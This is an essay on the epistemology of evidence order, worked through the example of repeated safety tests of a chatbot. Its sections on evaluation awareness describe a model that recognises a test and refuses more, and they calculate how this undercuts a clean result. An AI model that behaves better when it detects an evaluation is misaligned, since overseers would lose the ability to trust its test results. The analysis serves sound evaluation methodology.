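# Does the order of evidence matter? Early favourable evaluations, later tests, and how to report repeated testing

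## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Evidence about a claim often arrives over time, and people must decide whether its order should affect their conclusion. Philosophers and statisticians treat this as a problem about rational belief. Medical researchers face it when a promising early trial is followed by a disappointing one. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models face it because they test a model several times before releasing it, and the results can disagree. The awkward case is when later tests contradict or discredit an early favourable result, meaning a result that supports the claim its sponsor hopes to make.

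### A test of 99 prompts

Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if its failure rate, the share of dangerous requests that it answers when it should refuse, is below 3%. To check, the developer independently draws 99 dangerous requests, submits each once as a prompt (the input a user gives a model), and passes the model if it refuses all 99. A model that fails exactly 3% of the time refuses one prompt with probability 0.97 and all 99 with probability 0.97⁹⁹, about 4.9%. Models with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass. The developer chose 99 because it is the smallest number of prompts that keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, the customary limit. With 98 prompts, that chance could be as high as 5.05%.

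The model passes. A few weeks later a second team submits 99 new prompts and counts four failures. The combined failure rate is four in 198, or 2.0%, which is still under the limit. But a model that fails exactly 3% of the time would do that well or better about 29% of the time, so the combined record is much weaker evidence than the original test seemed to provide. Whether it is fair to combine the two runs depends on how the second came about and whether both teams tested the same thing.

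Even without a second team, a clean run supports less than people tend to think. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does not cause the harm in question. Its rule of thumb is that after n trials with no event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is 3/n. For 99 prompts that is 3.0%, the same as the developer's limit, which was reached by a different method. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 33 of the 99 prompts concerned weapons, the clean run is compatible with a failure rate of about 9% on weapons. The guide for reviewers also advises them to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. For a chatbot, that means asking whether the person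 or program grading the answers would have recognised a harmful one.

A failure rate also has to refer to a defined population of requests. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of its guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, and advises evaluators to define which they are estimating. The developer's 3% refers to the wider population, so independence matters, because 99 rewordings of one request would mostly reveal how the model handles that request. The model's responses also vary by chance, and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% even with fixed prompts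 and the setting that controls randomness set to zero.

### Four ways in which sequence can matter

Two reviewers could read the same two runs in opposite orders, one starting with the clean run and the other with the run that had four failures. Both would end up with the same 198 outcomes. If their verdicts differed, the order would have altered the judgement, and the question is whether it should have.

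The reviewers in the previous paragraph had a fixed set of results, but early results can also determine what evidence is collected. If the chatbot had failed on prompt 60, the developer might have abandoned the run, changed the test and started again. Because every answer came back clean, the developer stopped at 99 and perhaps never paid for a harder test. Statisticians use the term "optional stopping" when investigators look at the data as they arrive and use them to decide whether to continue.

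The second team might also learn something about the test itself. For example, the developer may have trained the model on the same 99 prompts, or the model may recognise when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. The 99 refusals still happened, but the discovery changes how easily a bad model could have produced them, and so how strongly they count as evidence.

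Finally, the model itself may have changed between tests. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and developers keep adjusting them after the initial training to refine its behaviour. Along the way they save copies called checkpoints. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a checkpoint as data capturing the state of a model's parameters during or after training. *Training checkpoints*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library TensorFlow, specifies that a checkpoint records the exact value of every parameter. Two checkpoints with different values are, strictly speaking, two models, even if they share a name. If the second team tested a later checkpoint, the clean run and the four failures may both be accurate, each for its own model. A release decision should rest on the behaviour of the release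 candidate, the checkpoint the developer intends to release to users. An earlier checkpoint's pass applies to the release candidate only to the extent that the training in between left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

In practice, changes to the model and changes to the test occur together. A developer who sees a failure, retrains the model and tests it on new prompts has changed both. A reader who sees only the final successful run cannot tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

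### Probabilities and error rates

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that evidence can count for or against. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the chatbot fails 1% of the time and that it fails 3% of the time. In *Bayesianism II*, Easwaran (2011) sets out the usual notation. P(H), the prior, is someone's degree of belief in hypothesis H before an experiment, and P(H | E), the posterior, is their degree of belief after learning the result E. Statisticians call P(E | H) the likelihood of the hypothesis. Easwaran finds this name confusing, and it is, because P(E | H) measures how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true, which does not on its own settle how probable the hypothesis is.

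A likelihood ratio is one likelihood divided by another, or how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. A 1% model passes the test with probability 0.99⁹⁹, about 37%, and a 3% model with probability 4.9%, so a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 in favour of the better model. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 7.5 to 1, or 88% for the better model, while someone who starts at 10% for the better model ends at 46%.

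This step uses conditionalization, the rule that the new probability of a hypothesis should equal its old probability conditional on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the rule with two conditions, that the learner has become certain of the evidence and that the evidence includes everything newly learned. A developer who updates on the clean run but leaves out an earlier failed attempt has broken the rule, even if the multiplication is correct.

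Many scientists prefer methods that need no prior. They name an explanation they want to rule out, the null hypothesis, and ask how surprising the data would be if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 3% or more. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis, of data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. For 99 prompts with no failures, the p-value is 4.9%, calculated for a failure rate of exactly 3%. The Berkeley statistician Stark (2016) explains that a small p-value leaves two possibilities: the null hypothesis is false, or it is true and something unlikely happened. A procedure's false positive rate is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. For the 99-prompt test, this rate is at most 4.9%.

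The probability that a model is bad given that it has passed is different from that figure. After a pass, the probability that the model is the 3% model is 12% with even prior odds, and 54% for the person who started out pessimistic. The word "positive" is also misleading, because it refers to rejecting the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the model fails too often, so a false positive means concluding that a model is safe enough when it is not. If the developer had instead made "the model is safe enough" the null hypothesis and waited for data to overturn it, a false positive would have been a false alarm, and the model would almost always have passed a very small test.

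Error rates are properties of procedures, and every procedure includes a stopping rule, stated or not, that determines when data collection ends. Two examples are "stop after 99 prompts" and "stop once 99 prompts in a row have come back clean". Under the second rule, any model that does not fail every time will pass if testing continues long enough.

### What a model can do and what it does

Tests of AI models fall into two broad groups. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Safety evaluations, as the term is used here, measure what a model does when it has the choice, or what its safeguards, such as a filter on its answers, prevent. The 99-prompt test is a safety evaluation. Researchers call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way its propensity, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*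 (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as the two things that empirical assessments of AI systems examine.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evidence that a system can complete a task is a poor guide to when it will attempt it. *PropensityBench* (2025) provides some supporting measurements. It compared models' safety scores with their ratings on a widely used measure of general language ability and found a correlation of only about 0.10, so knowing how able a model was would have helped very little in predicting how safely it behaved.

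Favourable results also mean different things in the two groups. In a test for a dangerous capability, the favourable result is that the model could not do the task. One verified success by a later team disproves the claim that the model cannot do it at all, while a long run of failed attempts may only show that the testers lacked the right tools or gave up too soon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which people or programs search for ways to make a system misbehave. The number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change what the search finds, and finding no risk does not imply that the risk is low. In a test of behaviour, a single failure is less decisive. It disproves a failure rate of zero, but the claim was "below 3%", and it takes some arithmetic to state how strongly four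 failures in 99 prompts count against that.

Neither kind of test can currently certify a model as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying this about its own testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

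### Why false reassurance usually costs more

A safety test can go wrong by passing a model that is not safe enough or by holding back one that is. In the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, written for the American Statistical Association, Benjamini and co-authors advise considering the consequences of incorrect decisions when setting a threshold, if a decision needs one. In safety testing, the two kinds of error have unequal consequences.

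A false alarm wastes time and money and delays any good the model would do. It also tends to get corrected, because a developer who doubts the alarm has a strong incentive to investigate. False reassurance removes that incentive, and the developer releases the model. If the model then gives harmful answers to 3% of dangerous requests, a service that receives 10,000 such requests a day gives 300 harmful answers a day. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations and that the measures available at that stage have limited effect. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

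The imbalance changes how much evidence a release needs. Suppose that releasing the 3% model would be 20 times as bad as withholding the 1% model. Then the developer should release only if the probability of having the 3% model is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With even prior odds, that probability is still 12% after 99 clean prompts, so the developer should wait even though the model has passed its test. The probability falls below 4.8% only after 147 clean prompts.

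"Usually" is needed here because the ratio of 20 is an assumption, and because withholding some models, such as one that finds security flaws before attackers do, would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can entrench useless measures if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. A strict test can also fail models that meet the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through the 99-prompt test without a failure, so its developer will usually have an honest reason to want to test again.

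## Theory: when the order of evidence makes no difference and when it does

Someone who conditionalizes ends up in the same place whatever order the results arrive in. The proof takes two lines. If E₁ and E₂ are two results, then after learning E₁ and then E₂ the probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H and E₂ | E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

= P(H and E₁ and E₂) / P(E₁ and E₂).

Swapping E₁ and E₂ does not change the last line. This requires only that the two results could have occurred together, since otherwise the last line divides by zero. Updating is therefore commutative, meaning that order does not affect its outcome. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, states this as an identity, with two consecutive updates equal to one update on both pieces of evidence together.

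### Two batches in two orders

Suppose that a safe chatbot fails on 0.5% of dangerous requests and an unsafe one on 3%, and that a reviewer gives each possibility a prior probability of 0.5. One team submits 99 prompts to a chatbot and gets 99 refusals. Another team submits 99 new prompts to the same chatbot and gets three failures. The chance of 99 refusals is about 61% for a safe chatbot and 4.9% for an unsafe one, so the first result has a likelihood ratio of about 12.4 in favour of safety. The chance of exactly three failures is 1.2% for a safe chatbot and 22.7% for an unsafe one, so the second result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.053, or 19 to 1 against safety.

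| Order | Prior for "safe" | After one batch | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean batch first | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Three failures first | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The odds start at 1, and multiplying them by 12.4 and 0.053 in either order gives 0.66, a probability of 0.40. The orders differ only in the middle column, so a developer who stops there will publish a very different conclusion depending on which team finished first.

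The order of individual prompts makes no difference either. Each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.995/0.97, or about 1.026, and each failure divides them by 6. One failure therefore cancels about 70 refusals, whether it comes on the fifth prompt or the last.

The clean batch has a likelihood ratio of 12.4 whether it comes first or later, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor. It raises the reviewer's confidence by 0.43 when it comes first, from a start of 0.50, and by 0.35 when it comes later, from a start of 0.05. The increases differ because the same multiplication of the odds changes the probability by different amounts at different starting points.

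### When tests overlap

The likelihood ratio stays fixed only if the batches are independent given the failure rate. If they are correlated, the reviewer has to take the first result into account when judging the second, whose likelihood ratio becomes P(E₂ | safe and E₁) / P(E₂ | unsafe and E₁).

Suppose team A runs 99 prompts, team B reruns 33 of them, and the chatbot always answers a given prompt the same way. Every response is a refusal. If A reports first, its result has a ratio of 12.4 and B's has a ratio of 1, because anyone who has seen A's results already knows what B will find. If B reports first, its result has a ratio of 2.3 and A's has a ratio of 5.4, which comes from the 66 prompts B did not use. The two ratios multiply to 12.4 in either order.

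So we can't say how much B's test contributed without specifying what the reviewer already knew. This is a problem for any safety report that credits one particular test with settling the matter. It is also a common mistake to treat the two tests as independent. A reviewer who does so will multiply 12.4 by 2.3 and get about 29, more than twice what the data support.

### Whether the results concern the same thing

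The proof also assumes that both results bear on the same hypothesis about the same object. This assumption caused trouble when Jacobs sent a short puzzle to about a hundred colleagues in AI and statistics. In the puzzle, a disease affects 5% of people, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who do not. Three tests give two positives and a negative. Jacobs asked how probable that outcome was and how probable the disease is now. He left respondents to decide whether all three tests were on the same person.

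Jacobs received 17 replies, which differed considerably. If one person took all three tests, the outcome has a probability of 0.29, and the probability of disease falls slightly, from 5% to 4.3%. If each test is like drawing a new person, the outcome has a probability of 0.31, and averaging the three separate updates raises the probability of disease to 7.3%. The two calculations move the estimate in opposite directions, though neither depends on the order of the tests. The same problem arises with checkpoints, and the multiplication in the table above is right only for three tests of one checkpoint, not for single tests of three.

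The order of asking can also change the answers. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives the example of a pundit who offers a serious opinion if consulted first, but takes offence and says something wild if a rival was consulted first. Similarly, a developer who hears of three failures may retrain the model before the next batch, which can change that batch's results. The requirement to condition on everything learned covers this case, because the reviewer has learned that the batch was clean after the model was retrained on the failures.

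### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Graders are often unsure what they have seen. Suppose a batch has 98 clear refusals and one ambiguous answer, which declines the request but then says something that might be usable. Let E be the proposition that this answer was harmful. If E is false, the batch has no failures and the probability that the model is safe is 0.93. If E is true, the batch has one failure and the probability is 0.67. A reviewer who is 80% confident of E cannot conditionalize on it, because that requires being certain of E.

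The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. When the probability of E moves to a new value x, Jeffrey conditionalization sets

P′(H) = P(H | E) · x + P(H | not-E) · (1 − x).

This is a weighted average of what the reviewer would believe if E were certainly true and what they would believe if E were certainly false. It assumes that whatever changed the reviewer's probability for E did not change those two conditional probabilities.

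Here order can matter. Suppose the reviewer starts with a probability of 0.5 for E, which puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80. A close reading of the answer raises the probability of E to 0.8, and "safe" drops to 0.72. A conversation with a chemist then lowers the probability of E to 0.3, and "safe" rises to 0.85. If the shift to 0.3 comes first and the shift to 0.8 second, the reviewer finishes at 0.72, because the later shift completely replaces the earlier one.

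Correlated propositions cause a subtler version of this. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a reader of two newspaper columns about candidates for different seats, X and Y. The reader starts with probability 0.3 that both win, 0.1 that only X does, 0.2 that only Y does and 0.4 that neither does. Moving the probability that X wins to 0.8 and then the probability that Y wins to 0.6 leaves X at 0.78 and Y at 0.60, because the change to Y also lowers X. The reverse order leaves X at 0.80 and Y at 0.74.

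Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that two such shifts commute exactly when the shift on E leaves the probability of F unchanged and the shift on F leaves the probability of E unchanged, as Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. Diaconis and Zabell called this condition Jeffrey independence. The election example violates it, since moving the probability of X to 0.8 raises that of Y from 0.50 to 0.67. Two shifts of a single proposition to different values also violate it, because both set the same probability and at least one must change it.

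### Recording the strength of the evidence

Many philosophers saw this as a defect in Jeffrey's rule. The repair starts from a remark Rudolf Carnap made to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A reviewer's new probability of 0.8 reflects everything the reviewer knows, including what they knew before the latest observation. Two people who both reach 0.8 may therefore have learned different things.

Hartry Field showed in 1978 how to separate what is new in an input from what was already believed. He described each input by the number it multiplies the odds on E by, now usually called a Bayes factor. When someone conditionalizes on a certain result, this factor is the likelihood ratio. In the example of the ambiguous answer, the odds on E start at 1. The close reading moves the probability to 0.8 and the odds to 4, so its factor is 4. Moving from 0.8 to 0.3 takes a factor of about 0.11. In the reverse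 order, the move from 0.5 to 0.3 has a factor of about 0.43, and the move from 0.3 to 0.8 has a factor of about 9.3. The evidence therefore differs in strength between the two sequences, even though both include the values 0.8 and 0.3.

If the strength of each piece of evidence is held fixed instead, both orders give the same result. A close reading with a Bayes factor of 4 and a conversation with a factor of 0.43 bring the odds on E to 1.71 in either order, a probability of 0.63, and the probability of "safe" ends at 0.76. Wagner generalised this in 2002. He argued that identical learning means identical Bayes factors, and that the worry about order came from representing identical learning by identical final probabilities. Identical Bayes factors guarantee that the two orders agree, and in nearly all cases the orders agree only if the factors are identical.

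The change has to be measured in odds. Jeffrey tried a simpler measure, the ratio of the new probability to the old, and Wagner describes how it failed. A ratio of 1.6 takes 0.5 to 0.8, but it would take 0.7 to 1.12, which is not a probability. Jeffrey found a correction but never published it.

Order can matter in practice because people often combine opinions by averaging them. A reviewer at 0.5 who averages with a colleague at 0.8 and then with another at 0.3 ends at 0.475. In the opposite order, the reviewer ends at 0.60. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting four fairly mild conditions, only one makes Jeffrey conditionalization commute in general. That rule multiplies the odds, which is Field's proposal in another form. It combines opinions of 40% and 80% into about 73%, where averaging would give 60%. One of the four conditions is that both opinions carry equal weight,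 which they concede is often false.

Multiplication also has a problem, which Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980. Field had attached the factor to the sensory stimulus, so a reviewer who reads the ambiguous answer three times, at a factor of 4 each time, would go from 0.5 to 0.98 without learning anything after the first reading. Wagner replies that Field's mathematics does not need that physical interpretation. If the factor measures what someone learned, a repeat reading that teaches nothing has a factor of 1. This seems right, but somebody still has to judge how much of each input is new, because the formula does not determine that.

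### What "80% sure" means

A grader who writes "80% sure this was harmful" may be giving a final probability or the strength of the evidence, and the difference can be large. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, considers a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% certain that it was positive. If 80% is the new probability of a positive result, Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at about 12%. If 80% means that what the person saw favoured a positive result by 4 to 1, the probability of disease is about 3%. The second answer is lower because only about 6% of this population would test positive, and 4 to 1 evidence raises the probability of a positive result only to about 20%.

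The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method that gives 3%, and repeated updates by it give the same result in any order. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs to a new state of affairs and Pearl's method to add further information to them, though he admits that this guidance is vague. Munk, Mead and Wood give more definite advice in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022). They recommend Jeffrey's rule when a source states a distribution for the true value, and Pearl's method when the source states how strongly the evidence favours one value over another. In their example, a falling ball is timed at 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05, which could be a claim about the real duration or about the stopwatch. They add that physicists seem to use Pearl's method more often, even where Jeffrey's rule would usually apply.

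It is safer for graders to record the strength of the evidence separately from any prior expectation about how often the model fails. If a grader reports that the evidence multiplies the odds by 4, a reader with a different prior can apply that factor to their own odds. A reported probability of 0.8 is of little use to that reader unless they also know the grader's prior.

### Lange's defence and Cassell's reply

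Marc Lange argues in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000) that Jeffrey's rule needs no repair, because critics who reverse the inputs do not reverse the experiences behind them. The experience that raises a reviewer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 is weaker than the one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. The reversed sequence therefore contains different experiences, and a rule is not defective because different experiences lead to different conclusions. The same information should lead to the same conclusion in any order, but Lange argues that the supposed counterexamples never present the same information twice.

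Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that if Lange's defence is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule differ in kind from the inputs to ordinary conditionalization, and are worse because of that difference. Cassell concludes that the rule is defective in either case, because it either fails to commute its inputs or commutes inputs of the wrong kind.

Lange seems right that the example with inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 does not show anyone reasoning badly. But in ordinary conditionalization the input is a proposition such as "99 refusals", which a second person can use regardless of their prior, whereas an input of 0.8 already reflects the first person's prior. Field's factors largely avoid this problem, though Jonathan Weisberg has argued that rules which commute run into a different difficulty when a later finding undermines an earlier one.

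### When the hypothesis comes after the data

Order can also mean whether the hypothesis or the data came first. A developer might predict that a model will fail on fewer than 3% of requests and then test the model, or look at the results first and propose a hypothesis that fits them. Philosophers call these prediction and accommodation, and predictivists hold that successful prediction gives a hypothesis more support than accommodation does.

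At first sight, the mathematics does not depend on when a hypothesis was proposed. The likelihood P(E | H) contains no date, and a 3% model is equally likely to pass the 99-prompt test whether or not anyone had thought of the figure 3% beforehand. John Maynard Keynes treated the timing of a hypothesis as irrelevant to its support in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921).

Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), described a case in which the order of evidence does seem to matter. One person predicts the outcomes of a hundred coin tosses, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. Another person records the same 99 outcomes as they happen and then guesses the hundredth. Both now have the same hypothesis about all hundred tosses, and the same 99 outcomes agree with it. But almost anyone would trust the first person about the last toss and give the second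 person even odds of being right.

Bayesian arithmetic gives the same result. A guesser would get 99 tosses right with a probability of about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even if only one person in a million had a method that worked, the successful predictor almost certainly has one. The person who wrote the outcomes down would match all 99 with or without a method, so the match is no evidence of one. Maher argues that successful prediction is evidence that the method behind a hypothesis is reliable, which is a reason to believe the hypothesis. He read the history of the periodic table in the same way. Dmitri Mendeleev's table already fitted the known elements, but on Maher's account chemists became more confident in it when they found gallium and scandium, which Mendeleev had predicted. Historians disagree about how much those discoveries affected chemists' confidence.

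Colin Howson and Allan Franklin answered Maher in 1991, defending the view that timing has no evidential weight of its own. The coin case is compatible with that view because the observer knows that one person made 99 correct predictions, but knows only that the other can copy down what they see. Had the observer been certain that the predictor was picking heads and tails at random, the 99 successes would have been an astonishing coincidence, and the hundredth prediction would still have had an even chance of being right. Once the reviewer has conditioned on how each hypothesis came about, its date makes no further difference.

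Even so, dates are often informative in practice. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), attribute this to overfitting, which happens when a hypothesis matches the accidents of a particular data set along with any real pattern. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten scattered points and still predict the eleventh badly. If someone builds a theory on part of the data and then correctly predicts the rest, that success is some evidence that they avoided overfitting. A theory built on all of the data may avoid it too, but a good fit does not show this.

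This could easily happen with the three failures in the second batch. Suppose that the developer has 20 labels for prompts, such as "long" or "mentions a profession", and that each applies to a random half of them. Any one label has a 1 in 8 chance of applying to all three failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 93%. A developer who looks for a pattern will therefore nearly always find one, such as "the model fails only on long prompts", and with it a reason to think the problem is narrow.

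A reviewer who gave each of the 20 labels the same prior probability of marking the cause does not need to know when the developer thought of the explanation. If "long prompts" marks the cause, the failures were certain to carry that label, so the evidence multiplies the odds of that explanation over coincidence by 8, whether the developer named the label before or after the test. The reviewer makes an error by also raising the prior because the label fits well, treating "long prompts" as the obvious candidate when it was one of 20.

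Hitchcock and Sober therefore defend only a limited predictivism. If we know that a theorist guarded against overfitting, for example with a method that penalises each extra adjustable number, accommodation can be better because the theorist had more data. But outsiders rarely know how many labels a developer tried. If the developer commits to the claim about long prompts before a fresh batch of 99 prompts is opened, outsiders can use that batch to test the claim without taking the developer's word for how it arose.

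## Theory: how a later finding can undermine an earlier result

A second batch that contains three failures is evidence that the chatbot is unsafe. If the developer instead discovers that the chatbot could tell the first batch was a test, that reveals no harmful answers, but the clean result now seems to be weak evidence of safety. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of finding a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny the conclusion, and the second an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion.

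According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock was developing an idea of Roderick Chisholm's. Chisholm held that if a thing looks red to someone, they may presume that it is red until they learn, for example, that all the light in the room is red. The red light is an undercutting defeater because it doesn't show that the thing isn't red, since red things also look red in red light.

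Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. An ornithologist named Herbert says that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason Herbert gave for doubting the conclusion, so the original argument stands again. Simon's remark does not suggest that Herbert is wrong about swans, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck. Similarly, a clean batch regains its full strength as evidence if the report that the chatbot recognised the test turns out to be a mistake.

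Pollock also points out that rebutting defeat is symmetrical and undercutting defeat is not. If two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, each gives a reason to reject what the other says, and a listener with no other information should withhold judgement. Undercutting works in one direction, as when Simon's remark counts against Herbert's testimony but not the reverse.

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, describes a case closer to a failed safety test. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texan voters how they will vote. 87% say "Republican", and the pollster concludes that about 87% of Texans will vote Republican. The pollster then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins. This belief isn't evidence about how Texans will vote, but it removes the poll's support for the conclusion. Sturgeon doubts that Pollock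 ever properly explained how this works. Pollock described an undercutter roughly as a reason to doubt that the evidence would have been there only if the conclusion were true, but he kept rewording the description, which Sturgeon takes as a sign of weakness. Likelihoods make much of the idea precise. An undercutter shows that the evidence was nearly as probable under the rival hypothesis, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

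### A test the chatbot might recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can undermine a safety test in this way. The model might recognise a test from an artificial scenario, a phrase common to all the prompts or a question it saw in training. Testers have observed such recognition in current models. Training may have made a model more cautious with prompts that look like tests than with others, so its behaviour can differ without any intent to deceive. If the model would have given the same answers anyway, recognising the test does not undermine the result.

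Suppose that after the clean batch of 99 prompts, the developer discovers that any chatbot, safe or unsafe, had a 50% chance of recognising the test, and that a chatbot which recognised it would refuse everything. Of 1,000 safe chatbots, about 500 would recognise the test and pass. The other 500 would answer as they would answer any user, and 61% of them, about 304, would also pass, for a total of 804. Of 1,000 unsafe chatbots, about 500 would recognise the test and pass, and 4.9% of the rest, about 25, would pass by chance, for a total of 525. The likelihood ratio is therefore 804/525, or about 1.5, where the developer had thought it was 12.4. Although nobody has seen a new failure, a reviewer who had raised their probability that the chatbot is safe from 0.5 to 0.93 should now lower it to 0.61.

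More generally, let v be the probability that the result is valid, meaning here that the chatbot did not recognise the test. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.609v + 1 − v) / (0.049v + 1 − v).

As v falls from 1 to 0, the ratio falls from 12.4 to 1, most steeply at the start. At v = 0.95 it is already 6.5, so a 5% chance of recognition removes almost half the strength of the evidence.

A longer test of the same kind would not help. If the chatbot passed 300 prompts and the test were certainly valid, the ratio would be about 2,070. With a 50% chance that the chatbot recognises the test, the ratio would be 1.2, which is lower than for 99 prompts. Even a safe chatbot that does not recognise the test would fail at least one of 300 prompts about 78% of the time, so a perfect record mainly suggests that the chatbot recognised the test.

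This result assumes that the chatbot recognises either the whole test or none of it. If it had a separate 50% chance of recognising each prompt, its failure rate in the test would be half its usual rate. The clean batch would then have a ratio of about 3.5, and extra prompts would strengthen the evidence. So a developer who finds that a chatbot sometimes recognises tests also needs to find out whether it recognises a whole batch at once or each prompt separately.

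So far, the discovery could not take the reviewer's probability that the chatbot is safe below 0.5, because safe and unsafe chatbots were equally likely to recognise the test. Suppose instead that 80% of unsafe chatbots would recognise it and only 20% of safe ones. A clean batch would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.85, and the reviewer's probability would end at 0.46. The discovery would make a pass weak evidence against the chatbot, so it would be a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one.

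Undercutting also matters when the results already conflict. A reviewer who has seen the clean batch and the batch with three failures gives "safe" a probability of 0.40. If the reviewer learns that the chatbot had a 50% chance of recognising the first test but could not have recognised the second, the probability falls to 0.08, because the clean batch, which had offset most of the evidence from the failures, now offsets very little of it.

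### Allowing for a bad test in advance

A careful reviewer would have considered, before seeing any results, that a chatbot might recognise the test. Suppose the reviewer gives a 20% chance that the test is recognisable, meaning that any chatbot has a 50% chance of spotting it. Suppose also that the reviewer thinks whether the test is recognisable is independent of whether the chatbot is safe.

| Possibility | Before the clean batch | After the clean batch |
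|---|---|---|
| Safe chatbot, sound test | 0.400 | 0.615 |
| Safe chatbot, recognisable test | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| Unsafe chatbot, sound test | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Unsafe chatbot, recognisable test | 0.100 | 0.132 |

The first two rows sum to a probability of 0.82 that the chatbot is safe after the clean batch, so this reviewer never reaches 0.93. The probability that the test is recognisable rises from 20% to about a third, because a recognisable test produces clean batches more often. A clean batch is therefore some evidence that the test is bad, as well as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

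If the reviewer then investigates and finds that the test was recognisable, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability of "safe" falls to 0.61. If the reviewer finds that it was not recognisable, the probability rises to 0.93. The reviewer would reach the same figures by investigating the test first and running the batch afterwards. Ordinary conditionalization can therefore handle an undercutting defeater, and the order makes no difference, provided the reviewer had the defeater in mind from the start.

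### Weisberg's dilemma

The reviewer in the table was certain only that the record shows 99 refusals. A later finding could undermine even that, such as the discovery that the grading program counted some harmful answers as refusals. Philosophers called confirmational holists think everything we learn from experience can be undermined in this way. They hold that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs, and that some background belief could always undercut that support.

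Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule cannot both accommodate holism and make order irrelevant. In his example, a jellybean looks red, but the lights in the room turn out to have a red tint. Whether someone notices the jellybean or the lights first, they should end up no more confident that the jellybean is red than they were before entering the room.

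Under ordinary conditionalization, a person becomes certain of whatever they learn from an experience. If people always learn "the jellybean is red" from the red appearance, then even someone who already knows about the lights must become certain that it is red, which is absurd. If what they learn instead depends on their background beliefs, someone who knows about the lights learns only "the jellybean looks red". The order then matters, because someone who looked at the jellybean first became certain that it was red, and conditionalization never removes certainty. Saying that people learn only "the jellybean looks red" in both cases just postpones the problem, because a neurology laboratory might later tell them that they are poor judges of how colours look to them.

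Jeffrey's rule doesn't require the evidence to become certain, but the same dilemma arises. Suppose looking at the jellybean raises the probability of "red" from 0.1 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 81. By Wagner's result on Bayes factors, the two orders give the same final probabilities only if the look also multiplies the odds by 81 when it comes second. For the orders to agree, then, someone who noticed the lights first and still gives "red" a probability of 0.1 must also go to 0.9 on seeing the jellybean, just as they would if they didn't know about the lights.

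Weisberg traces the trouble to a property of both rules called rigidity. When a rule updates on "red", it changes the probability of "red" but leaves every probability conditional on "red" as it was. Before the look, the tint of the lights has no bearing on the colour of the jellybean. Writing P for the probabilities before the look and P′ for those after it, the argument is short:

P(red | tinted) = P(red), so P(tinted | red) = P(tinted).

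By rigidity, P′(tinted | red) = P′(tinted), so P′(red | tinted) = P′(red).

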